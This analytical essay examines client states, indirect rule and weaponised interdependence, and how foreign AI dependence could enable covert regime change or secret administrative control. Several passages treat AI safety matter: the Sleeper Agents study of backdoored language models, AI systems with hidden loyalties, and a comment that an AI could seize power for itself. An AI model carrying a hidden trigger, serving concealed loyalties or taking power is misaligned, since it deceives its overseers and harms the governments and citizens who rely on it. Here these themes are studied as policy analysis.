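A client state is formally independent, but a stronger state, the patron, oversees and protects its government. In *An Agent-Based Model of the Acquisition of U.S. Client States*, Sylvan and Majeski (2003) add that the patron must think the client's type of regime is worth considerable effort to preserve, and that the client's leading political forces must accept this as normal. The client also lets the patron watch its internal affairs, for example through military attachés. An ally need not, since a state can promise to defend another against invasion without supervising its government.

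By this definition, the patron cares about the type of regime, not particular leaders, so the client's own politics can decide who rules. Clients don't have to obey the patron, and they often oppose its foreign policy. They can even blackmail the patron, because they know it doesn't want the regime to fall. Sylvan and Majeski thought the United States had at least 60 clients in 2003, and their list includes Britain, Sweden and France. France was on it in 1966, when Charles de Gaulle told American troops to leave the country.

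A puppet government takes orders from the foreign power that put it in office, and its leader can expect to be removed for disobeying. After the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, it made Puyi, the last emperor of China, head of a new state called Manchukuo, where local ministers held office but Japanese officials made the important decisions.

Indirect rule is a method of control. A dominant state supports a local group that wants roughly what it wants, and the group governs.

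| | Who chooses the ruler | What happens if the ruler disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Client state | The client's own politics | Often nothing, unless the type of regime is in danger |
| Puppet government | The foreign power | The foreign power removes the ruler |
| Indirect rule | A local group with foreign support | The foreign power cuts its support, or replaces the ruler if that is cheap enough |

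These categories overlap in practice. A group that loses all its support at home depends entirely on the foreign power and becomes hard to distinguish from a puppet government. Much of the help patrons give their clients is also regime maintenance in O'Rourke's sense.

### Lake's account of hierarchy

The political scientist David Lake argues that states, although equal in law, are often arranged in hierarchies. In *Escape from the State of Nature*, Lake (2007) measured these hierarchies by states' security and economic relations. He found that subordinate states spend significantly less on defence, relative to the size of their economies, than other states. They appear to give up some of their sovereignty in return for protection. A ruler may therefore comply for the sake of that protection, without being threatened, although defence spending would also be lower if the patron forbade its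 subordinates large armies.

Lake's later work examines politics inside the subordinate state. *Indirect Rule* argues that an allied group there adopts policies the dominant state prefers in exchange for support. *How to Run an Empire* (Lake 2020) presents a simple model of this exchange, in which policy lies on a line from 0, the local opposition's preference, to 1, the dominant state's preference. The allied group's preference lies between them. Without foreign help, the policy is λπ, where π is the group's effort to influence policy and λ is its leader's competence. With foreign support worth γ, it becomes λ(π + γ). Part of the support goes toward suppressing the opposition, and part is given in return for further concessions from the group itself.

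Suppose the leader's competence is 0.8 and the group's effort is 0.5, which puts policy at 0.4 without foreign help. Support costing the dominant state 0.25 would move policy to 0.6. Whether the support is worth its cost depends on what the dominant state has at stake, such as a canal or a military base. If moving policy from 0 to 1 were worth 1 to the dominant state, the shift of 0.2 would be worth 0.2, which is less than the support costs. If the full move were worth 2, the shift would be worth 0.4, which is more than the support costs. Lake therefore expects indirect rule where the assets at risk are large and supporting the local group costs little.

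The size of the allied group affects the form indirect rule takes. Lake contrasts Adolfo Díaz, president of Nicaragua for most of the period from 1911 to 1917 and again in the late 1920s, with Konrad Adenauer, West German chancellor from 1949 to 1963. Díaz had a small following and needed American marines to put down a revolt in 1912, while Adenauer won elections. Lake argues that indirect rule through a small group has to be autocratic and that most people regard it as illegitimate, but that indirect rule through a large group is compatible with democracy. It can then look like voluntary cooperation and may even be hard to distinguish from it, since Adenauer would probably have wanted an American alliance whatever support he received.

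Indirect rule also has drawbacks, which Fordham lists in a review of Lake's book. Keeping the group in power may be expensive, and the group may draw its patron into unwanted conflicts. Indirect rule also leaves the opposition worse off, giving it reason to hate the foreign power. Fordham finds the account persuasive but thinks the book's own cases show that other processes are also involved.

In Lake's model, the dominant state can also replace the leader, at a cost that he rates as low in the Caribbean and Central America between 1898 and 1932. He expects frequent replacements there. He also rates these leaders' competence as low to moderate, so some may have been willing to do what Washington wanted but unable to do it. This could explain why replacements would be frequent even though a leader who can easily be replaced has every reason to obey.

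### Egypt, 1942

Where a ruler could deliver what the foreign power wanted, a credible threat of removal was sometimes enough. Britain had recognised Egypt as a sovereign state, but a 1936 treaty let British troops reoccupy the country in wartime. In June 1940 King Farouk gave in to British pressure to part with his prime minister, Aly Maher. Hare, the American chargé in Cairo, reported in *The Chargé in Egypt (Hare) to the Secretary of State* that Farouk held out until the last moment and appealed to King George, who politely declined to intervene.

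*The ‘Abdin Incident After 70 Years* (2012), by the editor of the Middle East Journal, describes a harsher confrontation two years later. German forces under Erwin Rommel were advancing towards Alexandria, and the Egyptian government had just fallen. Britain wanted Mustafa Nahhas as the next prime minister. He led the Wafd, a nationalist party that Britain had traditionally opposed but now needed because it was popular. Farouk proposed a coalition instead, but Nahhas refused to join it.

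On 4 February 1942 the British ambassador, Miles Lampson, gave King Farouk until six in the evening to appoint Nahhas prime minister. At nine Lampson arrived at the palace with tanks, the commander of the British troops and an abdication document for the king to sign. Farouk agreed to appoint Nahhas and kept his throne for another ten years.

If Farouk was Egypt's effective leader, neither the 1940 nor the 1942 episode is a regime change, because he stayed in office. A coder who thought the prime minister held the real power might count 1940, when foreign pressure forced the prime minister out, but not 1942, when the post was already vacant.

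Farouk knew exactly what Britain wanted, could comply by making one appointment, and could see that the British were able to depose him that night. Threats are less likely to work when the demand is vague or the ruler can't meet it.

The arrangement also made Farouk look weak, because he had saved his throne at the expense of Egypt's sovereignty, and it damaged the Wafd's reputation for standing up to Britain. Muhammad Naguib, an army officer, offered to resign because the army had not had a chance to defend the king. In 1952 he led the coup that overthrew Farouk. The problem of two masters can therefore affect a ruler whom no foreign power installed.

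### Weaponized interdependence

A foreign power can also threaten to cut off something that the ruler's country needs. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how it can do this through the global networks that carry money, information and goods. These networks tend to become centralised because businesses prefer to join the ones that most others already use. A few hubs then handle much of the traffic. A state with authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could watch every inmate. It can also keep others from using the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

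Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 2012 European governments, under American pressure, had SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Regaining access was one of the benefits Iran received under the 2015 nuclear agreement. But sanctions also hit Iran's oil exports, so it is hard to say how much the loss of SWIFT contributed to the agreement.

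A state can use a network in this way only if it has physical or legal control over the hubs, alone or with allies, and has laws and agencies that let it give orders to the organizations that run them. The United States met both conditions in finance. On the internet, it could make companies hand over information about foreigners, but it had no comparable institutions for making them cut other countries off. American intelligence agencies therefore monitored a great deal of internet traffic, but the government rarely used the internet as a chokepoint.

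The method works poorly where buyers have many suppliers, as in the oil market, or where the target is largely cut off from the world economy. Even where it works, the state gains a "bargaining advantage" (Drezner 2020, *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*), and the target can still refuse the bargain.

The usual reply is that using the advantage weakens it, because governments that see others lose access have a reason to look for alternatives. Farrell and Newman note that when the United States barred the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from buying American components, China put more priority on making its own chips. Russia responded to threats over SWIFT by exploring other payment systems. But leaving a large network is hard, and governments stay as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Farrell and Newman think the greatest danger for the United States would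 be if its European allies left, because they control important hubs or could build their own.

### How much other countries depend on foreign AI

American companies make the most powerful AI models, and the United States and China have a large share of the world's top AI researchers, computing power and investment, according to Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). But the two countries are far from equal. Private investors put $286 billion into American AI in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure, according to Huxiu's *拼不过中美，又不甘依附* (2026), which summarises Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because it leaves out state funding. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per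 cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

An AI company does not fit Farrell and Newman's theory perfectly. Banks have to use SWIFT because other banks use it, but a ministry can switch to another AI model even if nobody else does. It depends on a supplier to the extent that the supplier's model is better and switching is difficult. Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and cheap or freely available ones the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, losing access to the best model is an inconvenience. If it is large and AI is improving quickly, the leading country has the means and the motive to restrict access, a future Winter-Levy calls "Chokepoint World".

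Some events of 2026 already resemble this kind of dependence. In April, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Those organisations could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but a less certain gain in finding them. The restriction was a private company's decision and had a plausible safety reason, but it still meant that foreign governments depended on an American firm for the chance to test their own systems with the model.

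Anthropic later extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks afterwards, in June, the American government ordered it to cut off foreigners from both Mythos and Fable, a more limited public version. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the service for everyone, including Americans. The government also kept OpenAI from publicly releasing its newest model, then lifted the restrictions on both companies.

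The United States evidently has the legal power to cut off other countries' access to AI. In Farrell and Newman's account, it lacked that power over much of the internet. But the June order was clumsy because it also hurt American customers. Better identity checks would fix that problem and make a future threat more credible. The government did not publicly demand anything from the countries that lost access, so the episode shows that a cut-off is possible, but not that it can change a foreign government's behaviour.

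China is developing similar legal powers. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that is already public. A foreign ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model could therefore keep using it, since China could not take back the file, but the ministry might not get later versions.

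The International Criminal Court did not give way to US pressure in 2025, and it looked for another software supplier. In February, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor, over its arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. The judges refused in July to withdraw the warrant, and in October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

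Ukraine had less choice. In March 2025, a few days after President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in front of reporters, the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing. It also blocked Ukraine's access to the commercial satellite images it had been supplying. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States restored its help. Ukraine was at war and could not have replaced the weapons or the information within a week, but it lost both at once, so their effects can't be separated.

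### What middle powers are doing about it

Governments outside the United States and China have made many plans to reduce their dependence on foreign AI but have finished few of them. More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have paid for their own computing capacity, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). The European Union's planned gigafactories, which are large computing centres, should start operating in mid-2028. Japan's Noetra project expects to have a model that handles text, images and other kinds of data in the same year. Switching becomes harder once a system is part of everyday work, so some of these alternatives may arrive too late for the governments that need them most.

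In the Brookings study, Douglas Rediker says he thinks no middle power can build everything itself. He recommends "modular sovereignty", which means keeping an alternative at the points that matter most, such as data, models or computing capacity, and accepting dependence elsewhere. Without such an alternative, he argues, dependence becomes subordination. He also suggests that governments use their purchasing, about €2 trillion a year in the European Union, to give local companies their first customers.

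Many governments have instead bought "sovereign AI" from American companies. According to a Stanford report described in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026), these products often give a country more control over where its data is stored and whose laws apply, but not over the underlying technology. A data centre in Paris that runs an American model on American chips may satisfy French privacy law, but it won't protect France if the supplier has to stop providing updates.

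Another approach is to make the dependence mutual. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Winter-Levy thinks a hold over some part of the supply chain would be useful in almost any future. The economist Caffarra attacks a related proposal in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She expects that combining Europe's industrial data and expertise with American models would make Europe more dependent. They may both be right, since ASML's machines are very hard to replace, while a European factory's data might be useful to an American company only until the company has trained its next model.

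Middle powers may also cooperate with each other. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI*, sees this idea behind Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's visit to Europe in September. Or they can use both Chinese and American technology, which gives them a second supplier but does not make them independent. A Chinese academic quoted by Wang (2026), in *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI*, has urged Beijing to make its AI products "indispensable" to these countries.

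### Three degrees of leverage

Dependence on foreign AI could let a foreign power influence particular policies, influence who stays in office, or control systems that do the state's own work. Foreign powers have done all of these by older means, but there is much less evidence that they can do so through AI.

| Degree | By older means | Through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage over single policies | Documented, as in Ukraine in 2025 | Cut-offs are documented, concessions are not |
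| Leverage over who stays in office | Documented, as in Egypt in 1942 | Conjecture |
| Control of the state's own functions | Documented, as in Dominican customs from 1905 | Dependence is documented, foreign control is conjecture |

Leverage over single policies is the most likely to come first. A foreign power needs only to threaten a loss that the ruler would consider worse than giving way, and it can choose demands that the ruler can meet quickly. Successful threats are hard to find in the record. If a government drops a tax on foreign technology companies because it fears losing access to a model, neither side has much reason to say so. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such pressure has not happened.

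Deciding who stays in office is much harder. Suppose that a country's hospitals, banks and tax offices all rely on a foreign AI model, and the supplier's government threatens to withdraw it unless the president resigns. The threat works only if losing the model would cause severe disruption, no substitute is available in time, and the president's supporters blame the president more than the foreigners. They might well blame the foreigners more. Zelensky changed his position on a ceasefire when the United States suspended its help, but he remained president, even though Trump had called him a dictator a few weeks earlier. Delcy Rodríguez has cooperated with Washington since Maduro's capture, but she faces American force and American control over oil revenue, so her cooperation is not evidence for this kind of leverage either.

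A foreign power might find it easier to help a compliant ruler than to threaten a defiant one. In Lake's terms, access to AI would be part of the support, γ, that the dominant state gives its local allies. A government with the best systems for policing, propaganda and public services might be more secure than its rivals, and would know that its advantage depended on the supplier. Supplying AI could be cheaper than sending marines, which would make indirect rule worthwhile in more countries. No study has tested whether foreign AI keeps any ruler in power.

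From 1905 American officials collected the Dominican Republic's customs duties, its main source of revenue. They passed 45 per cent to the Dominican government, and most of the rest went to foreign creditors. The country still had its own president, but he did not control this revenue. A foreign power could gain similar control through an AI system that assessed taxes, awarded benefits or chose military targets, if it could alter the system's results and local officials had stopped checking them.

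Rediker warns that countries could lose control through dependence on foreign systems while keeping their formal sovereignty. Many governments already depend on foreign software to run important services, but this doesn't mean they obey foreign governments. A ministry that buys American computers still makes its own decisions. There is no publicly documented case of a state secretly changing an AI system to steer another government's decisions.

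Hiding harmful behaviour in a model is technically possible, though. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared and then act harmfully. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour from their largest models. A ministry that downloaded such a model could have trouble detecting the behaviour. If the ministry used the model over the internet instead, the supplier could change it at any time.

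This kind of control would also make the ruler's compliance less important. Lampson needed Farouk to sign an appointment, but a foreign power that controlled how a country collected its taxes or directed its army could get some of what it wanted without the ruler's agreement, at least until someone noticed.

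## Which variant fits a foreign AI power

No single variant fits, because a foreign AI power could get what it wants from another government by several methods, and only some of them remove anyone from office. Four hypothetical cases show which methods the existing definitions cover. In each, an elected president with real power plans an alliance with the foreign power's rival, and the foreign power wants to prevent it.

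- In the forced resignation, the foreign power's hackers shut down the country's banks and electricity for two days. Its ambassador privately warns the president that this will happen again unless he resigns. The president blames ill health and steps down, and a finance minister whom the foreign power chose in advance takes over.
- In the secret campaign, thousands of AI agents posing as citizens promote an opposition candidate who is against the alliance. The candidate beats the president in an honestly counted election.
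- The dependent ruler governs a country whose hospitals, banks and ministries rely on the foreign power's AI models. After a private hint that it might withdraw them, the president drops the alliance and stays in office.
- In the foreign-run administration, the president also stays, but AI systems from the foreign power assess taxes and direct the police. The foreign power secretly adjusts them so that inspectors and police keep troubling politicians who support the alliance.

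| | Forced resignation | Secret campaign | Dependent ruler | Foreign-run administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the effective leader lose office? | Yes | Yes | No | Not formally |
| Was there force or coercion? | Yes, if a cyber threat counts | No | Yes, but over a policy | No, only deception |
| Did the foreign power acknowledge its role? | No | No | It sells the AI openly but threatens in private | It sells the systems openly but hides the changes |
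| Did institutions change? | No | No | No | The same offices work differently |
| Did the state stay formally sovereign? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Downes | Leadership regime change, if a cyber threat counts | Not a case | Not a case | Not a case while the president holds effective power |
| O'Rourke | Covert regime change | Covert regime change | Not a case | Doubtful |
| Goemans and colleagues (Archigos) | Irregular or foreign removal if the threat comes to light, otherwise a regular exit | Regular exit | No exit | No exit |

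How Archigos would code the forced resignation depends on what its coders can find out. Goemans and colleagues treat voluntary retirement as a regular exit. They reserve foreign removal for direct intervention, but their more detailed codes for irregular exits include "the threat or use of foreign force". A coder who knew about the ambassador's warning could therefore defend either label, while one who knew only about the president's health would record a retirement. Downes relies on Archigos, so a well-hidden case could be missing from his list too.

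### Whether a cyber threat counts as coercion

Downes requires a "forcible or coerced removal", and he describes interveners coercing leaders into stepping down with threats of military force. Read narrowly, this excludes cyberattacks. But a blackout does much the same harm whether code or a bomb causes it, and the president resigns for the same reason. Since the definition concerns why the leader left, the choice of weapon should not determine whether a case counts.

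The wider reading needs a limit, though. If any serious harm counts, so do economic sanctions and perhaps a creditor's refusal to lend. Researchers would then have to recheck two centuries of resignations for financial pressure. International lawyers have a similar problem. The International Court of Justice's 1986 Nicaragua judgment treated coercion as the essence of unlawful intervention but did not define it.

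One workable test is whether the threatened damage would amount to an attack if soldiers caused it. A long blackout would pass, and destroying the central bank's records probably would too. Threatening to publish the president's private messages would be blackmail, and withdrawing an AI model is closer to a trade sanction, even if hospitals suffer. Under this test, a president who resigned to keep the country's AI supply would fall outside Downes's definition, even though the foreign power got the same result. This is awkward, but it keeps new cases comparable with the 120 old ones.

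A cyber threat also has to be believable, as the threat to Raoul Cédras was in Haiti in 1994, when he knew an invasion force was on its way. But hackers who prove they can get into a power grid also show its owners what to repair. The invented case avoids this problem with a two-day blackout, far longer than the attacks on Ukraine's grid achieved. The forced resignation fits the definitions best but may be the hardest of the four to carry out.

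O'Rourke does not list a secret ultimatum among her methods, but it still meets her definition because the foreign power hides its role. The 1948 directive that she treats as equivalent also lists sabotage and economic warfare. An open ultimatum would be harder to classify. If the foreign power announced that it would keep the banks offline until the president left, the operation would not be covert, and it would be overt in her sense only if hacking counts as military force.

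### An election won with foreign help

Downes leaves out rulers who lose an election, while O'Rourke includes secret foreign help in elections. They differ partly because O'Rourke counts attempts and Downes counts removals. O'Rourke therefore needs documents showing that a foreign government tried, while Downes would have to show that the foreign campaign made the ruler lose.

It would rarely be possible to tell whether secret foreign help decided an election. Suppose the challenger wins by 51 per cent to 49. Foreign help decided the result if it added more than one percentage point to the challenger's share. Levin's average estimate for covert help is 2.3 points, but his data are also compatible with no effect. If a two-point margin is too uncertain to judge, most elections will be too. It therefore makes sense to list the secret campaign as an attempt, not as a removal. "Covert regime change"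 is then a fair name for what the foreign power tried to do, and leaves open whether it made any difference.

A hacked vote count would be different, because the voters would not have chosen the winner. But fraud involves neither force nor a threat, so Downes's wording does not clearly cover it either. Under the Archigos rules, the president's loss of office would probably count as an irregular exit, because it would breach the country's own rules. As with the forced resignation, coders could classify it that way only if they knew what had happened.

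### When foreign systems do the governing

O'Rourke's definition of regime change includes altering a state's "administrative apparatus", but only as a means of replacing its effective leadership. The foreign-run administration plainly alters the apparatus. But a foreign power that controls the tax software while the president goes on governing has not replaced the leadership, so it has done only half of what she requires. The methods she lists support this reading, since they all concern who rules.

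The word "effective" makes the answer less certain. Rafael Trujillo remained the effective leader of the Dominican Republic while other men held the presidency. Suppose that foreign operators decided whom the police arrested, which firms paid tax and where the army went, and that the president could not reverse their decisions. The president would resemble one of Trujillo's stand-ins, and the person exercising power would be abroad. O'Rourke's definition would cover this case. Downes's still might not, because nobody had used force or threats, which is odd given that he compares regime change to installing new software.

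Control of one ministry would not be enough. A reasonable test is whether the president or the foreign operators prevail when they disagree. If the president can order a system shut off and officials can do its work by hand, the president still governs.

Even with a good test, the case would be hard to record in a dataset of leaders, which requires a date when each ruler's time in power ended. Control through software might grow for years without producing such a date. *Pathways to collapse*, an essay on how advanced AI could destabilise states, describes a similar process inside a single country, where a faction could steadily gain discretionary power without an open coup by controlling systems the government relies on.

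### When the intervener is a company

All three sets of rules require the intervener to be a state. O'Rourke writes that only states have attempted regime change since 1945, although others did so earlier. In 1855 William Walker, a Tennessean with a small private army, overthrew the government of Nicaragua and later ruled as president. In 1910 the Cuyamel Fruit Company hired mercenaries to overthrow the government of Honduras and protect the company's banana plantations. O'Rourke excludes such cases partly because private interveners probably have different motives.

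Her claim about the years since 1945 is slightly too strong. In March 2004 Zimbabwe arrested Simon Mann, a former British officer, and dozens of other men on their way to overthrow the president of Equatorial Guinea in a plot with private backers. AI could make private attempts more common. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, lists leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize a country. The paper is mainly about domestic coups, but a company that could take over its own country could presumably take over a weaker one.

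If a government orders a company to act, the government is the intervener and the company is its instrument. Governments can give such orders, as the United States did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic cut off foreign users. A company that toppled a foreign president on its own would be closer to Walker, and none of the three definitions would cover that case.

It is harder to classify cases in which a government knows of a company's plan and lets it go ahead. O'Rourke offers a precedent by excluding coups that American officials knew about but did not help to plan or carry out. Applied to companies, that rule is rather lenient, because a government can stop a firm on its own territory much more easily than it can stop a coup plotter abroad. But holding a state responsible for everything it could have prevented would count many private schemes as foreign policy. It seems better to require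 some active help from the government, such as a special licence or a supply of chips.

### Covert leadership change or a separate category

The simplest view is that a foreign AI power would be carrying out covert leadership change with new tools. That is right only if the power would change who rules, hide its role, and leave the institutions unchanged.

Only the forced resignation and the secret campaign change who rules. The secret campaign must stay hidden, but dependence is mostly visible, because contracts and export laws are public and a threat works only if the ruler understands it. The premise about institutions holds best, because a foreign power wants a decision about an alliance and doesn't need to write a constitution, though a foreign-run administration would change how the state works even without a new constitution. Covert leadership change therefore describes two of the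 four cases under O'Rourke's rules, and at most the forced resignation under Downes's.

An AI-assisted coup would fit better than any of them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI system for strategic advice, and a few officers hack it to tell everyone that their coup already has broad support. A foreign power that had supplied the system might not need to hack it. In Guatemala in 1954, American propaganda similarly convinced officers that a much larger invasion was coming. Downes would count such a coup as a leadership change, O'Rourke would count it as covert, and Archigos has a code for removal by the military with foreign support.

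O'Rourke's account of why states attempt regime change gives some reason to doubt one possible defence of the simple view, that a foreign AI power would usually choose methods like these whatever else it could do. She argues that negotiation and coercion may change what a government does but not what it wants, so the stronger state has to keep applying pressure. Regime change is attractive because the new government is expected to want what the stronger state wants. But repeating a threat is easy when the target needs a new software licence every year, so dependence weakens one of the main reasons for replacing a ruler.

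It does not remove that reason altogether. O'Rourke finds that states turn to regime change when they demand something that could make the target's rulers lose power, such as giving up weapons or an alliance with a powerful protector. A ruler who expects to lose power either way may as well refuse. In the invented cases, much depends on how badly the president needs the alliance. If it is only one policy among many, a hint about the hospitals' software could be enough to make him comply. If he would lose office without it, the foreign power would have to remove him or give him enough support to comply safely.

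The rival view is that dependence needs its own category, because the ruler stays in place and the available data would not show any change. A historian who relied on counts of fallen leaders could conclude that foreign control was disappearing while it was spreading. Peceny wanted to include pressure on allied governments, which is a precedent for a wider definition.

The dependent ruler does not need a new category, though. Giving a ruler access to AI as a reward for friendly policies is close to Lake's indirect rule, and threatening to withdraw that access is ordinary coercion. If either counted as regime change, so would nearly every case of an ally giving way to a supplier. Researchers coding cases would also have to distinguish obedience from agreement, which is hard even for a leader as well documented as Konrad Adenauer.

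The foreign-run administration has a stronger claim to being a separate variant. Indirect rule needs a local group that governs, while here the foreign power can act without the ruler's cooperation or knowledge. Foreigners have run parts of states before. From 1881 a council representing mainly European creditors collected several Ottoman taxes, and from 1905 American officials collected Dominican customs duties. But both arrangements were open, and the governments had agreed to them. A hidden version would be different enough to deserve its own name, perhaps "administrative control". The term would mean that a foreign power can secretly make or reverse decisions in a basic function of the state while the ruler remains in office.

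Researchers coding cases could look for this by asking who can alter the system, whether local officials can check its results, and whether they can do without it. These facts are easier to establish than a president's reasons for dropping an alliance, but they show only what a supplier could do. Since many suppliers can change their products remotely, the category should also require evidence that a foreign power altered at least one real decision. No publicly documented case would qualify yet.

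Cases would also be hard to count. Forethought notes that a few compromised systems could give rise to an entire AI workforce. If thirty governments bought the same compromised model, a researcher would record thirty cases when counting targets but only one when counting operations. The thirteen rollback campaigns of 1949 pose a similar problem.

### Whether the old failure rates would apply

The 39 per cent success rate of American covert campaigns is a poor guide to any of the four cases, because none of them involves arming rebels. Thirty-five of the 64 campaigns O'Rourke studied involved arming rebels, and only four of those succeeded. Of the other 29, 21 succeeded, or 72 per cent. This higher figure overstates how well covert action works, since it comes largely from easier targets and from favourites who might have won anyway. Still, much of the poor record comes from arming rebels,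 which a foreign AI power would have less reason to do.

AI could also make a large covert campaign easier to keep secret, because fewer people would be needed to run it. On Herbert Weisshart's estimate of the risk of informers, a team of five would have a 71 per cent chance of containing none, against 3 per cent for a network of fifty. The team could also stay in its own country, where the target's police can't recruit its members. It would still leave other traces, though. Anthropic, for example, discovered hackers it linked to the Chinese state because they were using its model.

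AI is less likely to solve the problem of finding a successor. O'Rourke regards a plausible alternative government as a precondition for regime change. The best alternatives can run the country, already have support there, and want what the intervener wants. American officials often struggled to find such people. AI could help a weak successor with administration, and a secret campaign might make an obscure politician popular, but neither would make the politician share the intervener's goals. A candidate who promises to oppose the alliance may change course after seeing the country's intelligence reports, and will still face the pressures that made the old president seek a protector.

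After a successful removal, one of Downes's two main mechanisms, the scattering of a defeated army's soldiers, would mostly be absent, because none of the four cases begins with an army's defeat. This lowers the risk of civil war compared with an invasion, but doesn't remove it. Guatemala's army was intact after the 1954 coup, and part of it rebelled six years later.

How the new ruler takes office also matters. Goemans and colleagues found that leaders who came to power irregularly were over three times more likely to lose it irregularly. The winner of the secret campaign would have entered office by the normal rules, so might avoid this danger as long as the foreign help stayed hidden. If the help were exposed, opponents could call the election a fraud, and a court might annul it, as happened in Romania.

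Elected rulers are also temporary. Half of the leaders in Archigos lasted no more than 729 days. A foreign power that relied on elections might have to intervene repeatedly and risk discovery each time.

Failed attempts might do more harm in total. In O'Rourke's data, failed covert campaigns made later military disputes with the United States more likely. If AI makes attempts easier and governments launch more of them, failures may increase even if the success rate rises. For example, six of ten attempts fail at a 40 per cent success rate, while sixteen of forty fail at 60 per cent. Some victims would never learn who was responsible, but others might blame the wrong country.

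### A ruler who needs no supporters

The problem of two masters would remain in its usual form in both cases where a new ruler takes over. The finance minister owes the job to a foreign ambassador, and the election winner has a secret that the foreign power could reveal. Both must also satisfy people at home who wanted the alliance. The dependent ruler has the same problem, even though no one installed them. AI that lets a ruler stay in power with little domestic support could change this.

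Forethought considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. It warns that leaders could have an AI workforce that obeyed them alone, that someone could build AI systems with hidden loyalties, and that a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. The first danger matters most here. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. A ruler who could replace them with machines would no longer have to win them over. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* makes the same point about governments generally, warning that nobody would be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order.

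Money could have a similar effect. *AI-Enabled Coups* compares AI with oil, which can make governments less accountable because they no longer depend on taxing their citizens. A government that lived on revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its people prospered. Few countries that import their AI would have such revenue, but a foreign patron could pay their rulers from its own AI revenue.

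O'Rourke found that the only installed leaders willing to serve the United States for long were those who remained heavily dependent on American aid, and they usually had great difficulty holding on to power at home. That pattern might not hold if AI-run police and soldiers protected a ruler from the public and the patron could switch them off, because the ruler might then be both obedient and secure.

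Which variant fits depends on whom the machines obey. If they obey the ruler, he no longer has to please the public and can also defy his foreign patron, at least until the machines need repairs or updates. Rwanda's client Laurent-Désiré Kabila soon turned on it and ordered its troops out of the Congo, even without such machines. A patron that foresaw this would keep some control over the machines, either openly or through a hidden loyalty. They would then protect the ruler from the public but not from the patron, and the case would start to look like a foreign-run administration.

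A ruler who suspected this would want systems from more than one supplier, as Forethought recommends for military AI. Independent experts could also check each system for hidden loyalties. But the report warns that these checks may fail when one AI project is so far ahead that only its own staff understand its systems well enough to examine them. This may be normal for a country that buys AI from abroad. Contracts can help a little. Forethought observes that government contracts often forbid the supplier to keep any data, which makes it harder for companies to prevent abuse. When the supplier is foreign, the same clause makes it harder for the supplier's government to watch the buyer.

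Safeguards in the leading country would not necessarily protect anyone else. The report tentatively proposes that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens but could still operate abroad. A government could follow that rule and still use the weapons to frighten a neighbour's president into resigning. The report addresses the rest of the world in one respect, warning that very rapid progress might make one country so dominant that people who seized power there could in effect control other countries too.

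There are good reasons to doubt that any of this is close. It requires AI to replace nearly all the people a ruler depends on, and no country has automated its army and police to that extent. Partial automation would leave engineers, guards and officials who could still refuse orders. There might be fewer of them, but each would have more power to cause trouble. Strikes would also remain effective until machines could do most of the economy's work.

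A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, the version of the report on the online forum LessWrong, raises a different doubt. Anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, and can't easily use people to control it. If its real goals differ from its instructions, the AI could take power for itself. An intervener would then face the principal-agent problem again, with the AI in place of the foreign-installed ruler, and might be even less likely to notice a problem when acting abroad.

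Automation could also bring back the danger of dismissed soldiers, even where no army was defeated. A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would dismiss large numbers of trained men, much as Paul Bremer did in Iraq.
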